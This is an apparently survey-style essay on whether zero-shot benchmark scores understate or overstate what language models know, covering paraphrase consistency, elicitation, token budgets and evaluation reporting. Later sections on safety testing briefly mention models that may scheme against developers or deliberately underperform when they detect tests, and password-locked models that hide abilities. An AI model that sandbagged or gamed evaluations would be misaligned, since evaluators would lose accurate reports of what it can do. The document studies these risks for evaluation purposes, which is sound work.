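Adding wordings can only shrink the set of facts that a model gets right under every wording and enlarge the set that it gets right under at least one. A single-template score is therefore a lower bound on knowledge if knowing a fact requires only one success, and an upper bound if it requires success under every wording. The irrefutability objection applies only to the first definition, because under the second a single fair failure shows that the model does not know the fact.

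### Paraphrases of the same query

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much the two definitions differ. Their test set, ParaRel, has 328 wordings for 38 of LAMA's relations, nearly nine per relation. They started with LAMA's templates, added the accurate paraphrases from Jiang and colleagues' collection, found others by searching Wikipedia, and wrote more by hand. Graduate students checked a sample and agreed with the researchers on 95.5 percent of it.

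The researchers tested consistency on 31 relations for which each subject has only one correct answer. They made the task easier than LAMA by letting the models choose only from the correct answers to the relation's questions. For each fact, they counted how often two wordings got the same answer, across every pair of wordings and whether or not the answer was right.

| Model | Right with at least one wording (%) | Right with LAMA's wording (%) | Right with every wording (%) | Pairs of wordings with matching answers (%) |
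|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 23.2 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 100.0 |
| BERT-base | 63.0 | 45.8 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| BERT-large | 65.7 | 48.1 | 29.5 | 61.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 56.2 | 39.0 | 16.4 | 52.1 |

BERT-large's score with LAMA's wording was about 18 points too low if knowing a fact means answering correctly under at least one wording, and about 19 points too high if it means answering correctly under every rewording. Its answers to different wordings of the same question matched 92 percent of the time for capitals but 44 percent for owners. Asked in three ways where Adriaan Pauw was born, it answered Amsterdam, which is correct, then Madagascar and Luxembourg.

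Giving the same answer every time doesn't prove knowledge either. BERT-large wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings the paper prints. A baseline that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent, and it gets more facts right under every wording than RoBERTa-base does. The stricter definition therefore needs a correction for guessing.

A model's score under the stricter definition can also rise without the model learning the tested facts. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further on three relations to make its answers agree across wordings. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right under every wording rose from 27.3 to 33.2 percent. More than half of this gain remained when they left out the part of the training that rewarded agreement, so practice with this kind of sentence may explain much of it.

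Newer models still change their answers when a question is reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used six multiple-choice tests and found that models, on average, gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70 to 85 percent of questions, and two to four different answers for the rest. Faghih and colleagues found that, in the worst case, a model's verdict on the original wording differed from its most common verdict for more than 23 percent of questions. Answers were even less stable on questions that models had first answered correctly, so a single right answer is often weak evidence of robust knowledge.

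The most recent result is more favourable. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) took 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from public online discussions and put each to both models in five forms, 30 times per form. The answers were highly consistent in meaning. But consistent answers can all be wrong, as with Yahoo! Messenger, and 15 questions on one subject are little evidence of what a model knows in general.

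Researchers disagree about how to describe a model that answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) suggests that such a model may have the knowledge but be unable to produce it reliably. Under the definition that requires a correct answer to every rewording, the same model doesn't know the fact.

### Knowledge as ability or as storage

The best argument for treating knowledge as a robust ability is that people who need an answer can't tell which wording of the question will get the right one. If they could tell which of the three birthplaces given for Pauw was right, they wouldn't need to ask. This definition also makes claims about knowledge easy to test.

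Taken literally, however, it is too strict. If a model had a 99 percent chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, it would answer all 100 correctly only 37 percent of the time. Researchers therefore have to allow some failures or test only a few wordings, as WikiProfile does with its four questions per fact.

Testers also have to decide which wordings are fair, and their intuitions about what people can handle are unreliable. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested an earlier assumption that people would do badly when an irrelevant remark replaced the instructions. They showed people two sentences with a comment about Middle English grammar between them. Without being told to, most people judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and they were right 79 percent of the time.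 GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Testers can avoid this by trying the wordings on people who know the answer.

Treating knowledge as stored information better explains how a model can recover a fact without learning anything new. For example, a model that names an award's date only after reasoning had presumably stored the date all along. Storage also matters for safety because, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, information that a model has stored but doesn't normally express could surface unexpectedly and reveal something sensitive. A model that fails to produce someone's medical records when asked in nine different wordings may still have memorised them.

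The irrefutability objection is most serious here, because a model might store information that no known method can find. Researchers can answer it by naming the method they used to test for knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues' ranking measure, for example, is always relative to a particular scoring method, such as a probe. A low score counts against the model's knowledge as measured by that method, though a better probe might still find the fact. In principle the measure covers every phrasing of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues used only one to save computation.

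### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models existed. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in linguistics, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to understand it.

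Psychologists distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to show it by finding what might be in the way and removing it. Babies drop toys as though they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In experiments where they only had to watch, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall.

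Removing an obstacle to performance can also help show that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. Firestone suggests that Nim's failure to learn the grammar makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

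This approach is the best reply to the irrefutability objection. A defender must name a specific obstacle, such as an awkward template, rather than say that some other prompt might work. Researchers can then remove the obstacle, and if the model still fails, that explanation is ruled out. The approach is less decisive for language models than for babies, because researchers know less about which obstacles affect models. For example, few people would have guessed that changing "plays in" to "plays at" could raise a score by 23 points.

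### What philosophers require

Philosophers usually require more for knowledge than a correct answer, and Fierro and colleagues turned five of their definitions into tests for language models. Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, but holds that nobody can have a belief in isolation. Fierro and colleagues' version of his definition requires a model to also accept whatever follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. Another definition requires a justification, which a model might supply through sound reasoning or researchers might find by tracing the answer to its training text. Linda Zagzebski's definition requires the believer to reach the truth by aiming at it, not by accident. The nearest existing test for this discards answers that the model could have guessed. J. L. Austin defines knowing something as being able to make correct and relevant statements about it.

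Under these definitions, a wrong answer to one question can count against knowledge of another fact. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether platypuses are mammals, it correctly said yes. But it also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. By Sartwell's definition, as the researchers apply it, the model therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. The model does pass the justification test, because it could explain the classification step by step. It also passes the test based on Austin, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals.

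Suppose a model says that platypuses are mammals but answers no when asked whether mammals lay eggs. The second answer is weak evidence that the model doesn't know platypuses are mammals, because many people who do know this would also answer no. Testing related facts is most useful when the connection between them is obvious and has no exceptions.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. About half of the philosophers rejected the true-belief definition, which is close to the one behind LAMA, and about half of the computer scientists accepted it. The survey left out Sartwell's requirement that a belief fit with related beliefs, so the philosophers may have been rejecting a weaker definition than his. Zagzebski's definition was more popular, with support from 62 percent of philosophers and 57 percent of computer scientists. Under it, a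 lucky guess doesn't count as knowledge however many times the model repeats it.

### How much a failed search proves

Failures can make it unlikely that a model has stored a fact without proving that it hasn't. Let $s$ be the probability, before testing, that the model has stored the fact. Let $m$ be the chance that a search misses a stored fact, and $h$ the chance that it produces the right answer to an unstored one by luck. If every attempt fails, the probability that the model has stored the fact is

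$$P(\text{stored}\mid\text{all fail})=\frac{sm}{sm+(1-s)(1-h)}$$

Suppose that $s$, the probability before the search that the model stores the fact, is one half, and that lucky guesses never happen. If the search misses only 20 percent of stored facts, finding no prompt that works lowers the probability of storage from 50 to 17 percent. If it misses 80 percent, the probability falls only to 44 percent. The possibility that another prompt would work is therefore a serious objection only if the search often misses stored facts.

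Failure is also stronger evidence that a model does not know something when the model has had more attempts. BERT-large got about a third of ParaRel's facts wrong under every wording, and Elazar and colleagues took this kind of result as evidence that the models had not stored a large part of the facts. But if each wording had a 10 percent chance of eliciting a stored fact, nine independent wordings would all fail 39 percent of the time. Real paraphrases resemble one another, so they would probably all fail even more often. With 1,000 independent attempts, even a 0.3 percent chance per attempt would produce at least one success about 95 percent of the time.

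Another useful check is whether further attempts still produce new answers. When Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, the last 200 added hardly any new likely answers. For questions about authors, they raised the total probability covered by Mistral's sampled answers by only 0.003. But sampling can miss stored facts even after it stops producing new likely answers. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56 percent of the questions, including the 9 percent for which the probe ranked the correct answer first. Some of these cases may be luck, but the result suggests that a model can still have facts stored when repeating the same question no longer helps. A different kind of prompt may retrieve them.

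### Recognition and admissions of ignorance

If a model can't pick the right answer from a list or complete the passage that states it, that is stronger evidence that it doesn't know the answer than a failure to recall it. People, too, can often recognise an answer that they can't recall. WikiProfile's encoding test, which supplies the original passage, seems to miss few facts that models can readily recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, fewer than 0.5 percent of cases involved a model failing this test but reliably answering the ordinary questions without reasoning.

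That figure is more reassuring for small models, which failed the encoding test on many facts, than for frontier models, which failed it on only a few percent. It also doesn't count stored facts that a model fails to produce on either kind of test. Multiple-choice questions have their own weakness, because a model can fail a question in one format and answer it in another, as Elhelo and colleagues found.

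A model's reply of "I don't know" is weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a prompt with "I don't know" as a possible reply, and it gave that reply to many quite easy questions. When Davis reran some of them with a prompt that didn't suggest the reply, GPT-3 gave wrong answers. The "I don't know" replies may therefore have been accurate, but whether GPT-3 gave them depended on the prompt.

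The model's internal state might be a better guide. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained simple probes on smaller models to predict where a much larger model would be more confident about the next token. If only the smaller model is unsure, it may lack knowledge that the larger one has. But the smaller model may also have stored the fact and failed to recall it, and the larger model may be confident but wrong.

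### Facts that a model cannot have stored

Questions about invented people, or about events after a model's training, show how the model behaves when it has nothing to recall. If it does no better on real, older facts of the same kind, its right answers to those are probably guesses or inferences. This comparison is necessary because a model can answer consistently without recalling anything. Saynova and colleagues found that models sometimes gave an invented person the same nationality across many wordings of the question.

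*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions about cause and effect in sentences from their training data and in newer sentences they had not seen. The models' answers were no more consistent across paraphrases of the familiar sentences than across paraphrases of the new ones. This is evidence that they weren't relying on memory for the familiar sentences, but the task depends more on understanding a sentence than on recalling a fact.

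A comparison like this can't distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it stored but can't retrieve, because the model would do equally badly on both. Researchers can estimate how often a search misses stored facts by first teaching a model invented ones. That rate can be high. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a tester who used only questions would have wrongly concluded that models trained on one fixed biography per person had stored almost nothing.

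The strongest evidence that a model does not know a fact comes from its training text. Kandpal and colleagues removed the relevant documents and retrained their model, which gave them good reason, regardless of the prompt, to think that it had not stored the facts. Such experiments are too expensive to repeat for every fact, and outsiders can't run them on commercial models whose training text is secret. Even a complete search of the text can't always show that a model doesn't know a fact, since the model may correctly infer something the text never states.

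## Does the argument extend from facts to skills?

A model that infers an answer its training text never states is using a skill, not just recalling a fact. Since 2021, researchers have applied the lower-bound argument to skills such as translation, mathematics and breaking into computer systems. The argument is in one way stronger for skills, because a model can rarely translate a paragraph or break into a network by luck. But it is harder to define what the score is a lower bound on, and memorised answers can inflate the score.

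### Early results with GPT-3

Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 did much better with solved examples than without, and called language models "few-shot learners". Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, doubted that GPT-3 was learning much from the examples, since a handful of sentence pairs can't teach a model French. They argued that the examples mostly show the model which of its existing abilities to use, and that a clear prompt without examples could do the same.

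They tested this by having two sizes of GPT-3 translate French into English. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human translation.

| Prompt | Solved examples | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's format, published score | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-3 paper's format, published score | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
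| GPT-3 paper's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

In the last prompt, a masterful translator "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". With no examples, this prompt scored higher than the original format did with ten examples in the rerun. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the GPT-3 paper had significantly underestimated the model's zero-shot performance. However, none of their prompts matched the published scores with 64 examples, and because of the cost they ran the full comparison on only one task.

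Giving a model more help in the prompt doesn't always bring out more of its ability. Adding a single example to the "French:" and "English:" prompt lowered GPT-3's score. The model sometimes treated the example as part of a story and continued it.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got larger gains by starting the model's answer with the sentence "Let's think step by step". After the model wrote out its reasoning, they added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. They used a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The table shows the model's accuracy on two sets of arithmetic word problems.

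| Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight solved examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Even the improved zero-shot scores understated what the model could do, since examples with reasoning raised scores further. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that searched for a better sentence. It found one that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the aim is to be certain of the answer. This sentence raised the zero-shot scores to 82.0 and 43.0 percent. The search used questions with known answers, but a sentence this general could hardly give those answers away, unlike the tuned prompt that made BERT answer "bishop" every time.

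Some of the gains that Kojima and colleagues reported came from the format of the answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. But 12.7 percent is far below what guessing would score, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. When the researchers asked for the final answer with just "The answer is", the model scored 54.3 percent without reasoning and 52.3 percent with it. On MultiArith, reasoning still helped after the same change, raising accuracy from 22.7 to 79.3 percent.

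Kojima and colleagues said their results were a sign of "enormous zero-shot knowledge hidden inside LLMs". By "knowledge" they meant an ability to reason, which is quite different from the stored facts, such as birthplaces, that LAMA tests. A five-word prompt can't teach arithmetic, so the model must have learned it in training. But the prompt also gave the model more computation, because the model runs again for every token of reasoning it writes. Many people can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads, and it would be odd to say that they have a hidden talent for mental arithmetic. Similarly, the model's score of 17.7 percent without the prompt may be a fair measure of how well it could answer immediately, and too low only as a measure of what it could do with written working.

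Developers now train leading models to reason before they answer, so the sentence itself is mostly of historical interest. (Reasoning also helps models recall single facts, where there is nothing to work out.)

### Comparing people and models fairly

In 2022, Andrew Lampinen gave another reason to distrust low zero-shot scores. As Webson and colleagues summarise the argument, a model that has learned to imitate vast amounts of varied text can't easily infer that a bare question is a test. It might reasonably continue with a blank line for someone to fill in, or with a joke about the question. People in psychology experiments, by contrast, get instructions and often some practice before the test begins.

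Webson and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving people no practice. Each participant answered one test question before seeing any others, and the models got the same questions. Some of the instructions were misleading. For example, one asked whether two sentences meant the same thing, and the researchers wanted to see whether people and models would instead judge whether the second followed from the first. They chose pairs for which these two questions had opposite answers, so each response showed which question the person or model had answered.

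With that instruction, people answered the question they were given. GPT-4 and a smaller model, T0++, always answered the other one, and GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 did so 60 percent of the time. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied a lot.

Unequal conditions therefore can't explain every zero-shot failure. The models had a clear instruction and had been trained to follow instructions, and people coped with the same bare conditions. But the experiment shows only that GPT-4 failed to follow an instruction. Following instructions is itself a skill, and failing at it can hide other skills, so GPT-4 may still have been able to recognise a paraphrase.

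Webson and colleagues agree with Lampinen that solved examples are probably a better way to find out what a model can do. But examples can also change the task, as the researchers saw in a small pilot study with students. They told one student to judge paraphrases but marked the answers according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, and the student soon worked out the real question. Another student, given an instruction about grammar, became confused and did badly. A model that works out its task from examples may likewise have the underlying skill without being able to follow the instruction.

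These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-4's results suggest that newer models follow unusual instructions more faithfully.

### How skills differ from facts

LAMA's question about Dante has one answer, "Florence", which a model may or may not have stored. Translation instead draws on vocabulary, grammar and idiom, and a model might have most of what it needs but still fail. Asking whether a model has the skill makes little sense without saying how much help it may have. With enough examples, tools or further training, a model can learn to do something it couldn't do before, and the tester is then teaching it rather than revealing an existing skill.

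METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a practical way to make this distinction in its guidelines for evaluators. It calls a failure "spurious" if a little training or a better tool would fix it and the same fix would work on almost any set of tasks. Examples include refusing on ethical grounds, getting the format of a command wrong, and doing half of a task and then suggesting that someone else finish it. A failure with no obvious fix, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, is "real".

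METR recommends correcting spurious failures during the test or counting them as successes. It says evaluators should also try to fix real failures, but only on a separate set of practice tasks, and accept any that remain in the test. This separation makes it less likely that the fixes will contain answers to the test. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not checked by experiment that failures divide neatly into spurious and real.

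The other important difference is what a memorised answer shows. A model that has read that Dante was born in Florence and repeats it has shown exactly the knowledge that LAMA is meant to measure, but a model that repeats a programming solution it has read may not be able to program at all. Contamination, the presence of test material in the training text, can therefore raise a test score above the model's actual skill.

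Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 programming tasks, 15 of them by repeating solutions it has memorised. It solves 25 of the other 85, or 29 percent. If the memorised tasks are about as hard as the rest, 29 percent is a better estimate of its skill, and its score of 40 percent is not a lower bound on that skill.

METR advises evaluators to choose tasks with no published solutions, and developers to filter solutions out of the training text. One sign of memorisation is that a model writes a complete, working program straight away when the task would normally require testing and debugging. Another is a long word-for-word match with an existing solution. METR wants evaluators to have specific evidence of this kind before they throw out a high score. That is sensible in safety testing, where dismissing a real success as memorisation could be dangerous.

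### How scores rise with the number of tokens

Many current models work as agents, which run commands, read the results and try again, sometimes for hours. How far an agent gets depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use. *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent.

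The effect was especially large in hacking tests. About 8 percent of AISI's short cyber tasks remained unsolved until the token limit reached at least 10 million. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could complete "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI also estimated the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, beyond which a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. For the best models on cyber tasks, this was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so testing with a low limit also misses some of the progress between models. The trend for the past year's leading models was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit.

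The accompanying paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), measures gains relative to the limits that published tests usually set. The table shows the average for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Test | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
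| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming tests are much smaller than the 25 percent in AISI's summary because the usual limits are already high. Scores on HealthBench barely improved, even with a limit more than 600 times as high. Medical questions may depend on knowledge that extra working can't supply, but McFadyen and colleagues say the automatic marking or their agent setup could also be responsible.

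AISI calls a score a lower bound if it is still rising when the test stops. A score that has stopped rising isn't necessarily the maximum, because different tools or a different way of using the tokens might raise it.

Some of these gains may come from extra guesses. The agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of them was right. This scoring method has the same weakness as the oracle scores for LAMA prompts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told the agents whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when they didn't. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most of the tests.

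The cyber results are stronger evidence of skill than those from Humanity's Last Exam because lucky guesses are a smaller problem. An agent usually has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and the researchers required at least two successes in five attempts when they compared which tasks different models could solve. The FrontierMath results are less reliable because the study used only 12 problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

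### Why safety tests need an upper bound

Nobody was harmed when tests underestimated how many birthplaces BERT knew, but underestimating a model's ability to help someone build a weapon could be disastrous. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability needs an upper bound on that ability, and a low zero-shot score doesn't provide one.

Developers rely on such arguments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that companies make a strong case that their AI systems won't carry out catastrophic sabotage, and says this case may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability.

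Reviewers raised a similar objection to Google DeepMind's argument that a model was not capable enough to scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the tests measured behaviour on specific tasks, whereas the safety claim was that the model lacked an ability. The reviewers also found that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested, so passing several of them was weaker evidence than it seemed.

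A clean test result can still be informative about a narrower claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much it should change our minds. Suppose that a model is either risky, with a chance $q_1$ of producing harmful output on each prompt, or acceptable, with a lower chance $q_0$. If $n$ independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the model is risky are multiplied by

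$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

One widely used test has 520 prompts. At that size, a clean result cuts the odds to about a fourteenth of what they were if the chances are 1 and 0.5 percent, but only to about three quarters if the chances are 0.1 and 0.05 percent. A test of ordinary size can therefore give good evidence about common failures but not rare ones.

These calculations concern how often a particular set of prompts produces harm. Kaur finds that a clean result, however many prompts the testers try, is almost no evidence about whether any prompt or tool could bring out a dangerous ability. But a single harmful output that they can reproduce is strong evidence that the model has the ability.

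As with stored facts, a failed search for a skill is stronger evidence that the skill is absent when the method would probably have found it if it were there. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled testing campaign has a 90 percent chance of producing harm from a risky model and a 10 percent chance with an acceptable one. One unsuccessful campaign would cut the odds that the model is risky to a ninth of what they were. But nobody knows these chances for a real dangerous ability.

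Researchers can test how well a method brings out a model's abilities by hiding some of them on purpose. *The Elicitation Game* describes models trained to reveal certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, so that researchers can check which methods work without the password. METR also suggests trying out test procedures on such models. A method that brings out an artificially hidden ability may still miss one that is hard to bring out for other reasons.

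Guidance for evaluators therefore stresses trying hard to bring out a model's abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. Its methods include prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several responses, and having copies of a model criticise one another's work. According to AISI, such methods can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

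METR acknowledges that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tools might achieve. Its guidelines instead ask evaluators to estimate the abilities that someone could reach with a plausible amount of further work. They say evaluators should add a safety margin and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve them. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, so a low score could also reflect deliberate underperformance.

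A careful estimate of what a model can do can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes discovered abilities in a model long after its release. As tokens get cheaper, a small group may become able to afford an attack that only a government could pay for today.

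## How should a zero-shot score be measured and reported?

A model's zero-shot score on the same questions can vary widely with the test set-up. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 open-weight models on 3,679 four-option questions, using 26 set-ups that varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. The highest-ranked model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31 to 89 percent, although each set-up was defensible. A single score means little unless the tester also reports the set-up and how much the score depends on it.

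### Writing the templates

Testers should write several templates before they see any results. If they keep rewriting templates until the score looks respectable, a long search will turn up some that do well by luck, even if no one intends to mislead. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into vectors, lets the people who submit a model choose its prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) reports that giving one model its best prompt while the others keep their defaults is enough to change the rankings meaningfully.

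There is no standard number of templates. If scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean score over ten independent templates has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is precise enough for many purposes. Ten near-copies of one template would be less useful because they would share its weaknesses.

A language model can write the templates. Mizrahi and colleagues judged 84 to 90 percent of their automatic paraphrases to be correct, and removing the bad ones barely changed how the models ranked. Checking the paraphrases by hand is still worthwhile when the score matters and not just the ranking, since a model may fail a bad paraphrase only because the question has changed.

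All the templates should be zero-shot. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five prompt variants for reasoning tasks, including one with three solved examples and another that asks for step-by-step reasoning. These comparisons are useful, but the spread in scores across them mixes the effect of wording with the effects of examples and reasoning.

### Deciding what counts as right

Testers should also decide in advance which answers to accept. LAMA marked BERT-large wrong for answering "dogs" instead of "dog", though the difference has no bearing on what the model knew. A tester can list the acceptable forms of each answer, or have another model judge whether a response means the same as the official answer and check a sample of its judgments.

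In multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of the options, both the right and wrong options need alternative wordings. Janeiro and colleagues' one-billion-parameter English model gained about 8 points on ARC-Easy when they reworded only the right answers and kept each one's most probable version, but lost about 12 when they reworded only the wrong answers. For questions where the model writes its own answer, they added paraphrases to the list of accepted answers, which closed the gap on Natural Questions between models that had learned from the same content.

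A report should state whether the model wrote its answers or the scoring program compared probabilities. Parupudi notes that widely used evaluation code compares probabilities by default, that testers of chat models usually have them write answers, and that papers often don't state which method they used. On average, models got 60 percent of the questions right under all six orders of the options, 40 percent under all four prompt formats, and 31 percent when the scoring method changed. The last figure doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method, because the probability-based tests also gave the model a sentence to complete instead of a lettered list.

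Developers' reports have sometimes disclosed even less. Mizrahi and colleagues pointed out that the papers introducing GPT-4, Gemini, PaLM and LLaMA did not give the templates behind their scores. Withholding the templates can keep test prompts out of later training text, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

The other settings to report are:

- whether the model reasoned before answering, and how many tokens it could use
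- the sampling temperature, the number of attempts and how several attempts became one score
- any tools the model had, and whether the prompt offered "I don't know" as an answer

These can matter more than the wording. In WikiProfile, for example, reasoning added more than 20 points to the share of facts that GPT-5 knew.

### Checking for guesses

Two easy checks help readers judge how many right answers could be guesses. The first is to calculate the majority baseline separately for each relation. The second is to run every template with the subject hidden and see which answer the model gives. With a chat model, the tester can replace the subject's name with "this person" or an invented name.

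Hiding the subject cannot give a higher guessing rate than the majority baseline, because no single answer can be right more often than the most common one, but it does show whether a template steers the model towards common answers. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the answer BERT-base preferred was right more than twice as often with AutoPrompt's templates as with LAMA's, so AutoPrompt's higher scores need a larger discount. Neither check detects guesses based on names, so testers also need questions like those in LAMA-UHN.

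### Mean, spread and best

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary of several templates depends on what the score is for. If $\varepsilon_i$ is a model's accuracy with template $i$, and there are $I$ templates, their two main measures are

$$\text{AvgP}=\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad \text{MaxP}=\max_i \varepsilon_i$$

The average score across prompts suits a developer describing a new model, since nobody knows how its users will word their questions. The maximum suits someone building a product around one fixed prompt. The two can differ widely. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B shared first place with a maximum of 74 percent, but their averages were 17 and 15 percent.

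The researchers also multiply the maximum by $1-(\text{MaxP}-\text{AvgP})$ to reward models that are both accurate and consistent. Falcon's combined score would be 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. This score may help a company choose a model, but it is a poor estimate of knowledge because it penalizes sensitivity to wording.

Testers can also report how many questions a model gets right with every wording and with at least one. Rewording barely changed GPT-4.1's average score on SimpleQA, but Faghih and colleagues found that the model got 25.0 percent of the questions right with every wording and 49.2 percent with at least one.

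The share of questions a model gets right at least once, or every time, means little without the number of attempts. In Parupudi's study, gemma4-31b got 98 percent of the questions right in at least one of the 26 set-ups and 4 percent right in all of them. A model that guessed independently on each attempt would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of getting a four-option question right at least once in 26 attempts.

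### Choosing the best prompt

Anyone who reports a "best" prompt should choose it on one set of questions and score it on another. Suppose ten templates all have a true accuracy of 50 percent, and a tester tries each on 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 58 percent by luck. If the templates share the same questions, their errors will partly coincide, which makes the exaggeration smaller but doesn't remove it. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes when the test conditions change, especially when the budget is small.

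Choosing a prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another protects against prompts that do well by luck, but not against prompts biased towards common answers. Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts on facts outside LAMA, but those facts belonged to the same relations and had many of the same common answers, so a prompt that favours "French" will do well on both sets. The best prompt therefore needs its own test with the subject hidden.

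### Testing many prompts at a reasonable cost

Running every template on every question is practical for a test like LAMA, where each answer is one word, but it takes much more compute when a model reasons at length. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the average across templates for OpenAI's models by picking a random template for each question, and repeated this 20 times. Even a single pass through the test gives an unbiased estimate of the average, but it gives little information about how much scores vary between templates.

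To estimate the maximum, they tried all the templates on 10 questions, the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 on the rest. The winning template's score on those last questions is slightly too high, because they also used those questions to choose it. Scoring the winner on a final set of unused questions would fix this.

Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval that estimates the whole range of scores from a small sample of answers. It first picks pairs of templates and questions so that every template, and every question, gets about the same number of trials. It then fits a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on how good the template is, $\theta_i$, and how hard the question is, $\beta_j$:

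$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

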